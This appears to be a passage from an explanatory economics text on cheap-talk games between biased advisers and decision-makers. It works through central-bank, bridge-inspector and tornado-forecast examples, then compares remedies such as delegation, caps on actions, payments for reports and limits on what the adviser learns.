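In Dilmé's central-bank example, the state is the level of investment that suits current conditions, and the banker wants firms to invest closer to a long-term goal than they would like. Suppose the goal is 0.6, all states are equally likely and the bias is b(θ) = 0.6 − θ. The running total of the bias rises until state 0.6 and then falls, but it is still positive at state 1, so the communicable state is 0. Coarseness rises from 0 in state 0 to 1.44 at the goal, then falls to 0.80 in state 1.

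A new banker takes over who is as concerned about low states as the old one but only half as biased in states above 0.6. The two sides' interests are now closer in every state above 0.6 and no further apart in any other. Yet reports on every state above 0.6 become less precise, while reports on the other states don't change.

This happens because the old banker leaned down above the goal, so each cell there had to be narrower than the one below it. The new banker leans down less, so if the cells kept their old widths, a banker at a boundary would prefer the upper message, whose midpoint is closer to the truth. The upper cell therefore has to widen, and so do the cells above it, because each cell's width is set relative to the width of the one below.

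A banker who is more lenient in low states has the opposite effect. The table shows how coarse the reports are for several replacements, each with the stated fraction of the old bias.

| Bias below 0.6 | Bias above 0.6 | Coarseness at 0 | At 0.6 | At 1 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All of it (old banker) | All of it | 0 | 1.44 | 0.80 | 1.07 |
| All of it | Half | 0 | 1.44 | 1.12 | 1.11 |
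| Half | All of it | 0 | 0.72 | 0.08 | 0.49 |
| Half | Half | 0 | 0.72 | 0.40 | 0.53 |
| A quarter | All of it | 0.28 | 0.64 | 0 | 0.48 |
| A tenth | All of it | 0.50 | 0.64 | 0 | 0.53 |

Halving the bias only in low states more than halves the loss. It reduces the loss slightly more than halving the bias everywhere does, because the remaining bias in high states makes the cells there narrower.

Reducing the bias in states below 0.6 makes reports more precise on average only up to a point. When that bias falls to four-ninths of its original size, the upward and downward biases cancel over the whole range, and average coarseness reaches its minimum of 0.43. Below that fraction, the communicable state jumps from 0 to 1. Coarseness then accumulates from the top down, and the bias in low states reduces it. Shrinking that bias further therefore makes reports on low states coarser, and average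 coarseness rises again.

Dilmé's general result covers any change that reduces the bias in some states, without reversing its direction, and leaves it the same elsewhere. Suppose that the communicable state does not move. If the bias in the altered states is inward, meaning that the sender leans towards the communicable state, the reduction leaves every report no more precise than before. If the bias is outward, every report becomes at least as precise as before. In both cases, the precision of reports on states between the communicable state and the altered ones does not change.

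What matters is the bias's direction relative to the communicable state, which in this example is 0, not the banker's goal of 0.6. The old banker's bias is towards 0.6 in both low and high states, so it points away from 0 in low states and back towards 0 in high states. Only a reduction in the high states therefore does harm. A reduction that covers both low and high states can help or do harm.

Shrinking the bias by the same factor in every state always makes reports more precise. The running total shrinks by that factor everywhere and its minimum stays in the same place, so coarseness falls in proportion. Any reduction in the bias also helps if the sender always leans in one direction, or if the bias is outward around a single agreement state, because in both cases the sender leans away from the communicable state throughout.

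This would be difficult to test in practice, because an observer who sees only vaguer announcements can't easily tell whether a central banker chose to say less or could no longer be precise and be believed. Kevin Warsh chose to say less when he took over as Fed chair in 2026. He promptly shortened the Fed's statement and dropped its guidance on coming interest-rate moves. Rugaber (2026), in *Warsh's gamble*, reports that Warsh thinks markets have come to depend too heavily on such guidance. The new banker in Dilmé's example, by contrast, may want to be just as informative as the old one but find that precise statements are no longer credible.

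### Choosing who reports

The same method shows which of two people should gather the information and which should act on it. Swapping their roles reverses the sign of the bias. If the firms knew the state and the banker made the decision, the firms would be biased away from 0.6, and the communicable state would be 0.6. With this swap, the average coarseness in the worked example would fall from 1.07 to 0.37.

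Dilmé proves that, when all states are equally likely, assigning roles so that the bias increases with the state makes communication at least as good as the reverse assignment. In one application, two workers on a joint project both want effort to suit the project, but one finds effort less costly. If the worker with the lower cost reports, that worker's bias is upward and grows with the state, like the earlier sender's bias of 0.08θ. If the other worker reports, the bias is the same size but downward, mirroring the 0.08(1 − θ) case. In the small-bias approximation, the second arrangement doubles the average loss, although in each state the workers disagree by the same amount under both arrangements.

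### How far the result reaches

These results hold as β approaches zero, and the approximation can be noticeably inaccurate at larger values. With β = 0.1, solving the boundary equation exactly for the old banker gives a loss of 0.0102 in the best equilibrium, compared with 0.0089 from the approximation. Halving the bias in high states raises the exact loss to 0.0103, while halving it in low states instead lowers the loss to 0.0042. Both changes are in the direction the approximation implies, but the percentage increase from the first is only about a third as large.

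The approximation also depends on smooth preferences. With squared losses, overshooting and undershooting by a small amount are equally bad. Dilmé (2023) drops this smoothness and finds that if the two sides differ in how much they mind small mistakes in each direction, an arbitrarily small bias can make communication very coarse in every equilibrium. Advice may therefore be of little use even when the two sides nearly agree on the ideal action.

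In inefficient equilibria, where the players use far fewer messages than the bias allows, the shape of the bias hardly affects precision, and more likely states get narrower cells. *Robust Information Transmission* (Dilmé, 2023) gives some support for expecting detailed communication. It shows that, under standard conditions, only equilibria with the largest possible number of actions survive every form of small communication cost. Gordon's test favours one cell fewer than the maximum for symmetric inward biases, but a single cell makes no difference to the limiting curve. None of these comparisons matter if the players babble, and Jain and Roy acknowledge the same weakness in their own results.

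Reports can also stay precise despite disagreement in other states if distorting them is costly. *Private Languages* (Bertomeu, 2026) considers senders who bear a cost for departing from a private reference point, such as an internal forecast or valuation model. Even a small cost allows an equilibrium close to full revelation, though senders inflate their reports more and more and bear the cost of doing so. A central bank with detailed staff forecasts may be closer to this case than to pure cheap talk.

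The theory also assumes that the state is a single number. The argument that coarseness accumulates along the line of states relies on a report on a high state being consistent with the reports on all the states between it and the communicable one. A central bank knows about inflation, employment and financial stability at once, and the proof does not determine how a disagreement over one affects reports on the others. Dilmé also excludes exact agreement over a whole interval of states, but allows very slight disagreement there.

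Finally, the receiver must know the whole bias function. Firms in the example know how lenient the new banker is in each state, so they immediately adjust how they interpret each announcement. In reality, they would have to infer the banker's bias from speeches and past decisions, and any doubt about it would bring back the problem that Morgan and Stocken found with stock analysts.

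## Advisers that diverge only in rare, important cases

In the central-bank example, the two sides disagreed in almost every state. Many advisers want what their principal wants in nearly every case and something different in only a few, but those few may matter most.

In a simple example, all states are equally likely, and the sender and receiver agree below 0.9. Above 0.9, the sender's preferred action differs from the receiver's by 0.01, so the average disagreement is only 0.001. A constant bias of that size would leave the receiver with a loss of about 0.00033. The figures below come from applying the boundary equation to this example, not from a published paper. Dilmé's curve is only a rough guide here, because its proof excludes exact agreement over a range of states.

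### A sender who exaggerates the rare cases

Suppose the sender wants a higher action than the receiver does only in states above 0.9. The sender can then report every state below 0.9 exactly. In the top tenth, the sender reports only whether the state is between 0.90 and 0.93 or between 0.93 and 1, and the receiver responds with an action of 0.915 or 0.965, respectively.

At the boundary 0.93, the sender prefers 0.94, which is 0.025 from both actions. At 0.90, the sender prefers 0.91, which is 0.005 from the lower action and 0.01 from the highest exact report, so a sender who has just entered the top tenth has no reason to pass the case off as ordinary. Three cells would not fit, because each must be 0.04 wider than the one below and the extra widths alone would add up to 0.12, while the top tenth is only 0.10 wide.

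The receiver's loss is (0.03³ + 0.07³)/12, or about 0.000031. That is less than a tenth of the loss from a constant bias with the same average, and about a hundredth of the loss when the bias is 0.01 in every state. All of the loss comes from states above 0.9. The sender's advice still helps in those states, since a receiver who knew only that the state was above 0.9 would have a loss of 0.000083.

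A larger bias makes the reports on rare cases vaguer until the bias reaches 0.025. At or above that level, the top tenth forms a single cell, the sender reveals only that the state is in it, and the loss stays at 0.000083. Even a sender who wants an excessive response to every rare case can still warn the receiver that one has arrived, because that sender does not want an overreaction in ordinary cases.

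### A sender who plays them down

Now suppose the sender wants a lower action than the receiver in states above 0.9. The bias grows steadily from zero at 0.90 to its full size of 0.01 at 0.92, rather than starting abruptly, because the boundary equation requires the sender's ideal action to rise with the state.

This sender cannot report any range of ordinary states exactly. Where the two sides agree, neighbouring cells must have equal widths, so if one ordinary cell had zero width, all of them would. But a downward bias requires each cell in the top part of the range to be narrower than the one below it, which is impossible if the cell below has zero width.

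The best equilibrium has thirteen cells about 0.074 wide and one at the top about 0.034 wide. The last boundary is at 0.966, where the sender's preferred action is 0.956, halfway between the two available actions, 0.929 and 0.983. Another equilibrium has eleven cells about 0.086 wide and two smaller ones at the top, 0.046 and 0.006 wide.

| | Exaggerating sender | Downplaying sender, best equilibrium | Downplaying sender, eleven wide cells |
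|---|---|---|---|
| Reports on ordinary states | exact | cells of 0.074 | cells of 0.086 |
| Loss from ordinary states | 0 | 0.00042 | 0.00056 |
| Loss from the top tenth | 0.000031 | 0.000028 | 0.000035 |
| Total loss | 0.000031 | 0.00045 | 0.00059 |

The two senders are about equally informative in the rare cases. They differ in the ordinary cases, where both have exactly the same interests as the receiver. In its best equilibrium, the downplaying sender causes about fourteen times the total loss that the exaggerating sender does, and 94 per cent of the loss it causes comes from the ordinary cases.

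The imprecision spreads because senders in rare cases want to use the reports that belong to high ordinary states, which leads the receiver to respond to those reports with a higher action. A candid sender whose state is just below 0.9 wants the receiver to take the right action, finds this response too strong, and so prefers the next report down. The receiver then responds more strongly to that report too, and the same shift repeats down to the bottom of the range.

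Disagreement does limited harm when it is rare. There is always an equilibrium with ten cells of width 0.1, in which the rare cases form the top cell and the loss is 0.00083. This remains an equilibrium under any downward bias, as long as the sender's ideal action still rises with the state. If the disagreement covered only the top hundredth, there would be a similar equilibrium with a hundred cells of width 0.01 and a loss of 0.0000083. Reports about ordinary cases therefore need not be coarser than the width of the range in which interests diverge.

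### What recognising the context is worth

Suppose the receiver can independently tell whether the state is in the top tenth, for example from a test that flags serious faults without measuring them. As with the investor who knows the bank's clients, the problem then splits into two games, and the downplaying sender can report ordinary states exactly. The sender's reports divide the top tenth into two cells, 0.07 and 0.03 wide, the mirror image of the exaggerating sender's cells.

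The test cuts the receiver's loss with the downplaying sender by 93 per cent, from 0.00045 to 0.000031. The whole gain comes from ordinary reports. In the rare cases, the receiver's loss rises slightly, from 0.000028 to 0.000031, so a receiver who judged the test only by the cases it flagged would conclude that it was useless. With the exaggerating sender, the test would add nothing, because that sender already reveals whether the state is in the top tenth.

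Real tests rarely use exactly the right threshold. The next table compares a test that flags only states above 0.95, which is too narrow, with one that flags every state above 0.85, which is too broad.

| States the receiver can recognise | Loss, exaggerating sender | Loss, downplaying sender |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.000031 | 0.00045 |
| Above 0.95 | 0.000015 | 0.00017 |
| Above 0.85 | 0.000031 | 0.00007 |
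| Above 0.90 | 0.000031 | 0.000031 |

With a downplaying sender, a test that flags too much is better than one that flags too little. The rare cases that a narrow test misses stay mixed with the ordinary ones and make all the reports below them vaguer, with cells 0.045 wide in the example. A broad test confines the vagueness to the flagged states, so only the ordinary reports between 0.85 and 0.90 become vaguer. The narrow test helps with the exaggerating sender because it divides the top tenth in two, which gives the receiver information that the sender would have withheld.

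Chen (2012), in *Value of public information in sender–receiver games*, identifies two classes of games in which a more informative public signal does not always make the receiver better off, because the sender may respond by revealing less. *In Simple Communication Games, When Does Ex Ante Fact-Finding Benefit the Receiver?* (2020) shows that in simple cheap-talk games with only two possible states or only two possible actions, learning something beforehand never makes the receiver worse off on average, provided that the players use the best available equilibrium.

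### When errors in rare cases cost more

So far, an error of a given size has been equally harmful in every state. Now let the stakes weight w(θ) measure how much harm it does in state θ. Where the stakes rise with the state, the receiver chooses a higher action within each cell than if the stakes were constant, just as when higher states are more likely.

Dilmé works out the general case in an appendix. If overshooting and undershooting cost the same, the earlier formula for coarseness still holds once f(θ), the density, is multiplied by the stakes weight:

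c(θ) = 8 × [∫ b(t) (f(t)w(t))^(2/3) dt] / (f(θ)w(θ))^(2/3)

The receiver's stakes-weighted loss is β/12 times the integral of c(θ)f(θ)w(θ). Probability and stakes appear in both expressions only as a product, so a state that is a tenth as likely as another, but in which errors are ten times as harmful, has the same effect on communication and the receiver's loss.

For example, with a constant upward bias, coarseness in state 0.5 was 4 when all states were equally likely and about 5.2 when the probability density fell linearly to zero. If the stakes rise in inverse proportion to the density, coarseness returns to 4.

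The adviser's own stakes have no such effect. An adviser on the boundary between two messages compares how far the resulting actions are from the adviser's ideal, and doubling the loss from both leaves the comparison unchanged. An adviser who cares intensely about the rare cases is therefore no more precise about them than one who cares a little, if the two want the same actions.

Dilmé also allows overshooting and undershooting to cause different losses. For many hazards, a response that is too weak does more harm than one that is too strong, so the receiver prefers to err on the strong side. This reduces the receiver's conflict with a sender who exaggerates hazards and increases it with one who downplays them. If the sender's losses are equally lopsided in the same direction, the effects of the two asymmetries cancel.

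The formula requires probability and stakes to change smoothly, but the boundary equation also works when they jump. Suppose errors in the top tenth are weighted a hundred times as heavily as other errors. The exaggerating sender's cells do not change, because the stakes are the same throughout the top tenth, but the loss rises a hundredfold to 0.0031. A constant bias of 0.01, with equal stakes in every state, would produce about the same loss.

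The downplaying sender still has an equilibrium with ordinary cells about 0.075 wide, and the loss is about 0.0035. With equal stakes, the downplaying sender caused a far larger loss than the exaggerating one. Now the two losses are nearly equal, because most of the loss comes from errors in the top tenth, where both senders are about equally vague. How much the direction of the bias matters therefore depends on how much the receiver values precision in ordinary cases relative to rare ones.

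### The missing alarm

A disagreement of 0.01 still lets both senders say something useful about rare cases. A large disagreement may prevent this, as an example with two states and two actions shows. Suppose an inspector reports to the owner of a bridge that is dangerous at one in every 1,000 inspections. The owner can close the bridge for repairs or leave it open. The inspector would lose business if the bridge closed, so he wants it left open even when it is dangerous. He and the owner want the same action at the other 999 inspections.

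The owner learns nothing from the inspector's reports. If the word "dangerous" led the owner to close the bridge, the inspector would never use it and would report "safe" every time. Wolitzky gives a sender who always wants the same action as a standard case in which every equilibrium is uninformative. An inspector who always reports "safe" is still right 99.9 per cent of the time.

A small change in what the inspector wants when the bridge is dangerous can reverse the outcome. Suppose the inspector loses 5 if the bridge is closed and 4, in reputation, if it collapses while open. The inspector then keeps quiet. Now suppose the loss from a collapse is 6, which is still only a tiny share of the total harm. The inspector, like the owner, then prefers to close a dangerous bridge and keep a safe one open, so honest reporting is an equilibrium.

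Lyu and Suen (2022), in *Information Design in Cheap Talk*, study games with two states and any number of actions. The sender publicly chooses what to investigate, sees the result in private and then reports it. A player's marginal incentive for an action is how much better the action is for that player in one state than in the other. If the sender's marginal incentives rank the actions in the opposite order to the receiver's, the sender cannot convey any information, even if both players rank the actions identically in one of the states.

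This happens with the bridge if the inspector minds a closure more when the danger is real, perhaps because it exposes earlier mistakes. If real danger makes closure more tolerable to the inspector but still unwelcome, the marginal incentives are aligned. Lyu and Suen show that this alignment is still not enough to make warnings informative when the receiver has only two actions. The sender must also want the receiver to act on the warning at some level of danger.

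The result can change if the owner has a third action, such as restricting the bridge to light traffic. An inspector who always prefers an open bridge to a restricted one, and a restricted one to a closed one, still reveals nothing. But if the inspector always likes the restriction best, or always likes it least, and the marginal incentives are aligned, the inspector can reveal some information for at least some initial probabilities of danger.

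In one of their examples, a policy maker whose first choice is always a small carbon tax advises the public on which tax to adopt. When the climate risk is low, the policy maker would rather have no tax than a high one. When the risk is high, the policy maker would rather have a high tax than none. After a warning, the public chooses at random between the small tax and the high one. The chance of a high tax deters the policy maker from giving a false warning, so the public can take warnings seriously.

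They also consider players who want the same action in one of the two states, as the inspector and owner do when the bridge is safe. If the sender would sometimes want the receiver to act on a warning, the sender's best investigation can produce conclusive evidence of the state in which they agree. A report of safety based on such evidence is reliable, though a safe bridge may not always produce it. The inspector who always wants the bridge open does not meet this condition, so the owner learns nothing from that inspector's report of safety.

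An adviser who overreacts to danger doesn't cause this problem. If the inspector wanted to demolish a dangerous bridge that the owner would only repair, the inspector would still tell the owner about every dangerous bridge.

### Why accuracy hides the missing alarm

Meteorologists faced the same difficulty in the nineteenth century. In 1884, Sergeant John Finley of the US Army Signal Corps published the results of 2,803 experimental tornado forecasts and counted 96.6 per cent of them as correct. Two months later, G. K. Gilbert pointed out that anyone could have reached 98.2 per cent by forecasting "no tornado" every time (Murphy, 1996, *The Finley Affair*).

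Finley's forecasts were nonetheless much more useful than the constant one. Finley forecast 28 of the 51 tornado cases. Stephenson (2000), in *Use of the "Odds Ratio" for Diagnosing Forecast Skill*, reports this as a hit rate of 55 per cent, with false alarms in 2.6 per cent of the cases without a tornado. In 1884 the philosopher C. S. Peirce proposed subtracting the false alarm rate from the hit rate. This gives Finley a score of 0.52 and the constant forecast a score of zero, because a forecaster who never warns has no hits and no false alarms.

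The inspector who always reports "safe" would score zero on Peirce's measure as well. If danger is rare, an inspector can have a high percentage of correct reports without ever reporting danger. How far a principal can infer an adviser's motives from a good record is a separate question.

### When to take precautions regardless of the advice

An owner who cannot rely on the inspector still has to decide what to do. Palmer and Richardson (2014), in *Decisions, decisions…!*, set out the rule that forecasters use for such choices. A precaution that costs C and prevents a loss L from some event is worth taking when the event's probability exceeds C/L. Someone with no useful forecast can use the event's long-run frequency as the probability, which means taking the precaution every time or never.

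Suppose that a collapse would cost the owner 1,000,000, that the bridge is dangerous at one inspection in a thousand, and that a dangerous bridge left open always collapses. Doing nothing then loses the owner an average of 1,000 per inspection. If repairs cost 500, the owner should make them every time, whatever the inspector reports. If they cost 5,000, the owner should never make them on the inspector's word alone, because paying 5,000 each time would cost more than the collapses.

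A biased adviser may be partly informative, and the same rule then determines how informative a warning must be to justify acting on it. Stephenson (2025), in *The Economic Value of Forecasts in Reducing Extreme Total Losses*, derives the conditions under which warnings beat both fixed policies. In the bridge example, where repairs cost 5,000, the warning must be more than five times as likely when the bridge is dangerous as when it is safe. Otherwise, even after a warning, danger is too unlikely to justify repairs.

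If repairs cost 500, the owner would repair the bridge without advice. A report of safety justifies skipping the repairs only if it is less than half as likely when the bridge is dangerous as when it is safe. The silent inspector reports safety equally often in both cases, so this inspector's report cannot justify skipping them.

Finley's forecasts meet both conditions for many users. A tornado followed 28 of the 100 warnings, but only 23 of the 2,703 forecasts of no tornado, or about 0.9 per cent. Anyone whose precaution cost between 0.9 and 28 per cent of the loss it prevented would have done best to take it only after a warning. The constant forecast was more accurate but could not have improved anyone's decision.

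Whether missed events or false alarms matter more also depends on the cost of the precaution. Stephenson's earlier paper argues that missing a tornado usually does more damage than a false alarm, and that the expected loss from catastrophes generally depends more on the hit rate. The 2025 paper shows that the false-alarm rate matters more once the event is rare enough, because false alarms can occur in the many cases without an event. If repairs cost 5,000, raising the false-alarm rate by one percentage point costs the owner about 50 per inspection, and raising the hit rate by the same amount saves about 10. If repairs cost 500, the first change costs about 5 and the second still saves about 10. The hit rate matters more when the precaution is cheap enough to take every time.

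These comparisons concern average losses, but some principals care more about avoiding a very bad run. Stephenson considers a month of daily frost warnings, with frost on one day in thirty on average and protection that costs a tenth of the damage from an unprotected frost. If that damage is counted as 1, never protecting costs 1 a month on average, and protecting every day costs exactly 3. Never protecting is cheaper on average, but if frosts are independent from day to day, about 1.7 per cent of months have four or more. A farmer who could survive a loss of 3 but not of 4 has good reason to protect every day.

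An owner who recognises the context can make up for much of the missing advice. Suppose all the dangerous bridges are of an old design that the owner can identify, and this design accounts for one inspection in a hundred. The chance of danger is then one in ten for the old design, compared with one in a thousand across all inspections. The owner can repair the old bridges every time and leave the others alone, without consulting the inspector. The table gives the owner's average cost per inspection.

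| Cost of repairs | Best policy with no useful advice | Cost with no useful advice | Cost if the owner can recognise the old design | Cost with an honest alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | always repair | 500 | 5 | 0.5 |
| 1,000 | either | 1,000 | 10 | 1 |
| 5,000 | never repair | 1,000 | 50 | 5 |
| 50,000 | never repair | 1,000 | 500 | 50 |

When repairs cost 5,000, an owner who recognises the design saves 950 of the 995 that an honest inspector would save. The saving shrinks as repairs become more expensive, because the owner still pays for nine unnecessary repairs for every dangerous bridge. Above 100,000, a one-in-ten chance of danger no longer justifies repairs, and the owner again does nothing. An honest alarm would still be valuable at that price, because it would identify which of the old bridges is dangerous.

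## What the receiver can change: delegation, payments and limits on what the adviser knows

The bridge owner copes with a silent inspector by repairing every bridge of the old design. A receiver may instead be able to change the rules, for example by delegating the decision, tying payments to reports or controlling what the sender learns. The figures below come from applying the published models to the earlier examples, unless a paper is named as the source.

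### Letting the adviser decide

Under delegation, the receiver promises to let the sender, who sees the state, choose the action. That action differs from the receiver's ideal by exactly b(θ), so the receiver's loss is the average squared bias. Vague messages add no further loss, because the sender doesn't have to report the state.

If the sender is biased upward by 0.01 only in the top tenth of states, the receiver's expected loss is 0.1 × 0.01², or 0.00001, under delegation and at least 0.00003 under talk. The table compares the two losses for other senders, using the best equilibrium for talk.

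| Sender's bias | Loss from talk | Loss from full delegation |
|---|---|---|
| 0.04 in every state | 0.0132 | 0.0016 |
| 0.08θ | 0.0080 | 0.0021 |
| 0.08(1 − θ) | 0.0181 | 0.0021 |
| Outward, 0.125(θ − 0.5) | 0.0030 | 0.0013 |
| Inward, −0.125(θ − 0.5) | 0.0069 | 0.0013 |
| Upward by 0.01 in the top tenth | 0.000031 | 0.000010 |
| Downward by 0.01 in the top tenth | 0.00045 | 0.000009 |
| Upward by 0.2 in the top tenth | 0.000083 | 0.004 |

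Mirror-image biases cause equal losses under delegation, because disagreement in one state no longer affects the action in another. Delegation therefore helps most with the sender who plays down rare cases, removing 98 per cent of the loss from that sender.

Delegation is better than talk when the bias is small because the loss from delegation shrinks faster as the bias falls. When a constant bias falls to a quarter of its size, the loss from talk also falls to about a quarter, but the loss from delegation falls to a sixteenth. In *Leveraging private information when interests diverge*, Dominguez-Martinez and Sloof (2026) summarise the standard result from 2002 that, if the receiver knows the bias, full delegation is better than talk unless the conflict is large relative to the receiver's uncertainty. They add that either can be better when the bias depends on something only the sender sees.

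The last row of the table shows how this can happen. The receiver already learns from talk that the state is in the top tenth, so the receiver's error is at most 0.05. A sender who makes the decision overshoots by 0.2 every time, and the expected loss is nearly fifty times as large. With an exaggerating sender, full delegation is worse than talk once the bias exceeds about 0.29 times the width of the range in which interests diverge. This threshold falls as divergence becomes rarer, from 0.029 for the top tenth to 0.0029 for the top hundredth.

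A sender who plays down rare cases is different. In an extreme version, the sender's preferred action rises only slightly above 0.9, however high the state. The receiver then loses 0.00033 by delegating, compared with 0.00083 under the best talk. But an owner gains nothing by delegating to an inspector who wants every bridge left open. That inspector would never close one, and an owner who could have repaired every bridge for 500 would lose 1,000 per inspection instead.

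Delegation also has a predictable outcome. *Optimally Biased Expertise* (2022) points out that delegation has only one equilibrium, whereas communication may end in babbling.

Delegation works only if the receiver keeps the promise to let the sender decide. A sender who chooses 0.94 in state 0.93 reveals the state, and the receiver would then want to correct the action. *Optimally Biased Expertise* explains that a receiver who is willing to override the sender cannot reproduce the delegation outcome through advice. The sender would expect the correction and allow for it, so communication would return to cheap talk.

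### Caps and gaps

The receiver can also let the sender choose from a limited set of actions. Alonso and Matouschek worked out the best set for any continuous bias function and showed that a single interval is best when preferences are sufficiently aligned.

A cap on the action protects the receiver from the sender who leans upward by 0.2. If no action may exceed 0.95, that sender chooses 0.95 throughout the top tenth and the right action everywhere else. The receiver's loss falls from 0.004 to 0.000083, which is also the loss under talk. For the sender who leans upward by 0.01, the best cap is 0.99, and it cuts the loss by only 13 per cent.

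When the sender responds too little to the state, the receiver may do better to ban actions in the middle. Melumad and Shibano found that with enough disagreement the best rule jumps from one action to another. For the earlier sender whose ideal action moves by only 0.3 when the state moves by 1, full delegation gives the receiver a loss of 0.0408. If the receiver allows only 0.25 and 0.75, the sender picks 0.25 when the state is in the lower half of its range and 0.75 when it is in the upper half, and the loss falls to 0.0208. Talk could produce the same outcome, but that equilibrium is unstable by Gordon's test. Under delegation, the receiver's promise to allow only those two actions sustains the outcome.

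A gap in the permitted actions also helps with the extreme sender who barely responds to rare cases. Suppose the receiver bans every action between 0.86 and 0.94. In the top tenth, the sender wants slightly more than 0.9, so it chooses 0.94, which is closer than 0.86. The loss falls from 0.00033 to 0.00011, even though the sender must choose 0.86 in ordinary states just below 0.9.

*The optimality of (stochastic) veto delegation* (2022) points out that no interval of permitted actions helps the receiver if the sender wants the same action in every state. The paper studies veto delegation, in which the sender makes a proposal and the receiver either accepts it or falls back on an outside option.

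Even well-chosen limits on delegation can do worse than talk. In Dominguez-Martinez and Sloof's model, a worker knows which of four states holds, and a manager must choose project A, B or C. The two agree in three states. In the fourth, A gives the manager 120 and the worker 10, B gives each of them 80, and C gives the manager 10 and the worker 120. If the fourth state has a probability of 0.4 and the others 0.2 each, the manager's average payoff under the model's formulas is 60 with full delegation and 70 when C is banned.

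Talk can give the manager a payoff of 75. When the worker asks for C, the manager chooses C with probability 7/11 and A otherwise. The risk of getting A makes a worker in the conflict state indifferent between asking for C and asking for the compromise, B, and the worker asks for B about 55 per cent of the time. If that worker had the power to decide, they would take C. The manager can't be sure of getting 75, however, because talk has another equilibrium that gives 70.

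### Paying for reports

Money can make a report credible if the sender has to pay more for the reports that tempt them. Suppose the receiver believes every report, and the sender pays t(θ) to report state θ. Honesty is the sender's best choice in every state if the payment rises at the rate

t′(θ) = 2b(θ),

provided that the sender's ideal action rises with the state. Up to a constant, the payment is therefore twice the running total of the bias, the same total that determined how coarse cheap talk would be.

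A sender who leans upward by 0.01 in the top tenth pays nothing for ordinary reports and up to 0.002 for the highest. The sender who leans downward faces the reverse schedule, paying about 0.0018 for each ordinary report and progressively less for reports of rare cases. The receiver can return the average payment in advance as a flat fee, so the sender in effect earns a bonus for reporting bad news.

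The bridge inspector who loses 5 from a closure and 4 from a collapse will report honestly if paid a bonus of between 1 and 5 for reporting danger. A smaller bonus would not make up for the extra loss from closing a dangerous bridge rather than letting it collapse, and a larger one would tempt the inspector to condemn safe bridges. If the inspector lost more than 9 from closing a dangerous bridge, but still lost 5 from closing a safe one, no such bonus would exist, because any bonus large enough to bring out a true warning would also make false warnings worthwhile.

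Kolotilin and Li (2021), in *Relational communication*, study payments like these in a relationship that continues indefinitely, with a new state in each period. Both the size and the direction of the conflict may vary with the state. No court enforces the payments, and either side can refuse them. An equilibrium with fully candid reports still always exists, even if the players care little about the future, because the sender makes the payment along with the report.

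The receiver may then be tempted to break the agreement. In the squared-loss game, the action that is best for the two sides together is θ + b/2, but a receiver who has learned the state would gain b²/4 by choosing θ instead. The receiver keeps to the agreement only if this gain is no larger than the discounted value of continuing the relationship. The gain is 0.000025 with a bias of 0.01 and 0.01 with a bias of 0.2. The agreement can therefore hold in ordinary cases, where the bias is small, and fail in the rare cases where it is large.

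Kolotilin and Li find that the sender should sometimes respond to this problem by withholding information. If the receiver's preferred action responds much more strongly to the state than the sender's does, the sender should pool the high-conflict states with some neighbouring states where the agreement would have held. In their example, an advocate always wants looser gun laws, while a politician wants whatever is most popular. When deregulation is very unpopular, the advocate does best to stay vague about how unpopular it is, since precise news would move the politician's choice too far from what the advocate wants. If the receiver is less responsive, the sender should disclose everything, as a studio should with a film director who cares little about profit.

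More patient players can share more information. Public information generally makes the relationship worse, because it can reveal the differences that the sender was hiding to keep the receiver cooperating. In the top-tenth example, by contrast, a test that flagged rare cases removed most of the loss. An earlier version, Kolotilin and Li (2020), adds that giving the sender the right to decide also generally makes the relationship worse, so a receiver can't assume that payments and delegation will reinforce each other.

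These results concern maximising the joint payoff, including money. Payments may also be illegal, as they are between lobbyists and politicians, which is why Kolotilin and Li describe understandings about payment as implicit.

### Limiting what the adviser learns

An adviser who can't tell which cases would hurt them can't selectively hide those cases. Suppose that, of every 1,000 bridges, nine have an ordinary dangerous fault and one has a dangerous fault that would expose the inspector's negligence. The inspector gains 2 when a bridge with an ordinary fault is closed and loses 10 when the bridge with the incriminating fault is closed. If a test reveals both the danger and its cause, the inspector reports the nine bridges and keeps quiet about the tenth. With a test that detects only the danger, the inspector gains 0.8 on average from each closure and so reports all ten.

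The method backfires if the loss in the awkward case outweighs the gains in the others. If exposure lowered the inspector's payoff by 20, the inspector would lose on average and would suppress all ten warnings.

Lyu and Suen analyse this trade-off in a model with two states. More information lets the sender make better use of what they know, but it can also worsen the conflict and strengthen the motive to misreport. A sender who first chooses publicly what to investigate can achieve every equilibrium outcome available to a fully informed sender, as well as some that are not, so learning more can leave the sender worse off. If the sender could secretly investigate further, they might do so, and the receiver would then have less reason to believe the report.

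The same idea helps with the sender who plays down the top tenth by 0.01. Suppose the sender observes ordinary states exactly but learns only that a rare case is somewhere above 0.9. The sender's preferred action in rare cases averages 0.941, which is closer to the receiver's response of 0.95 than to the response to any ordinary report. The sender therefore reports rare cases honestly, and ordinary reports become exact. The loss falls from 0.00045 to 0.000083. This works as long as the downward bias in the top tenth averages less than 0.025.

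The drawback is that the receiver learns less about the rare cases. If errors in those cases count a hundred times as much, the loss rises from 0.0035 to 0.0083, and the receiver would do better with the fully informed sender.

In *Delegated Expertise, Authority, and Communication* (Deimen and Szalay 2018), the expert chooses what to learn. The expert and the decision-maker agree on the status quo, but new information may lead them to want different changes. If the expert has the power to decide, they learn exactly which action is best for themselves and take it. The decision-maker's loss is then 2(1 − ρ) times the loss from keeping the status quo, where ρ is the correlation between the two ideal actions. Delegation is therefore worse for the decision-maker than keeping the status quo when ρ is below one half.

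An expert who can only advise knows that the decision-maker will discount advice based on the expert's own interests. If that discount is severe enough, which happens when extreme disagreement is likely, the expert prefers to learn precisely what suits the decision-maker and to remain partly ignorant of their own best action. Communication then beats delegation. This requires that the decision-maker can see what the expert studies, as a firm can see which files an in-house consultant requests, because an expert who could research in secret would have no reason to avoid learning their own best action.

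### Reporting costs and private anchors

Another remedy is to penalize distorted reports, as in Bertomeu's model, where departing from a private reference point, or anchor, lowers the sender's payoff.

Stricter enforcement can make these reports less informative. In Bertomeu's case with normally distributed states, suppose the anchor equals the state plus noise of the same variance. If the penalty for departing from the anchor is prohibitive, the sender reports the anchor, and half of the receiver's uncertainty remains. If the penalty has the same weight as the sender's loss from a wrong action, 28 per cent remains, and at a tenth of that weight, only 1 per cent does. When the penalty is small, senders spread their reports over a much wider range, so the differences between states are much larger than the noise from the anchor.

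The sender bears the cost of that stretching. With equally likely states and a constant bias of 0.04, Bertomeu's limit implies an average reporting cost of about 0.04, compared with a total loss to the sender of 0.0148 under cheap talk. The payment schedule above would cost this sender the same on average, but the receiver would collect that money, whereas no one collects the reporting cost.

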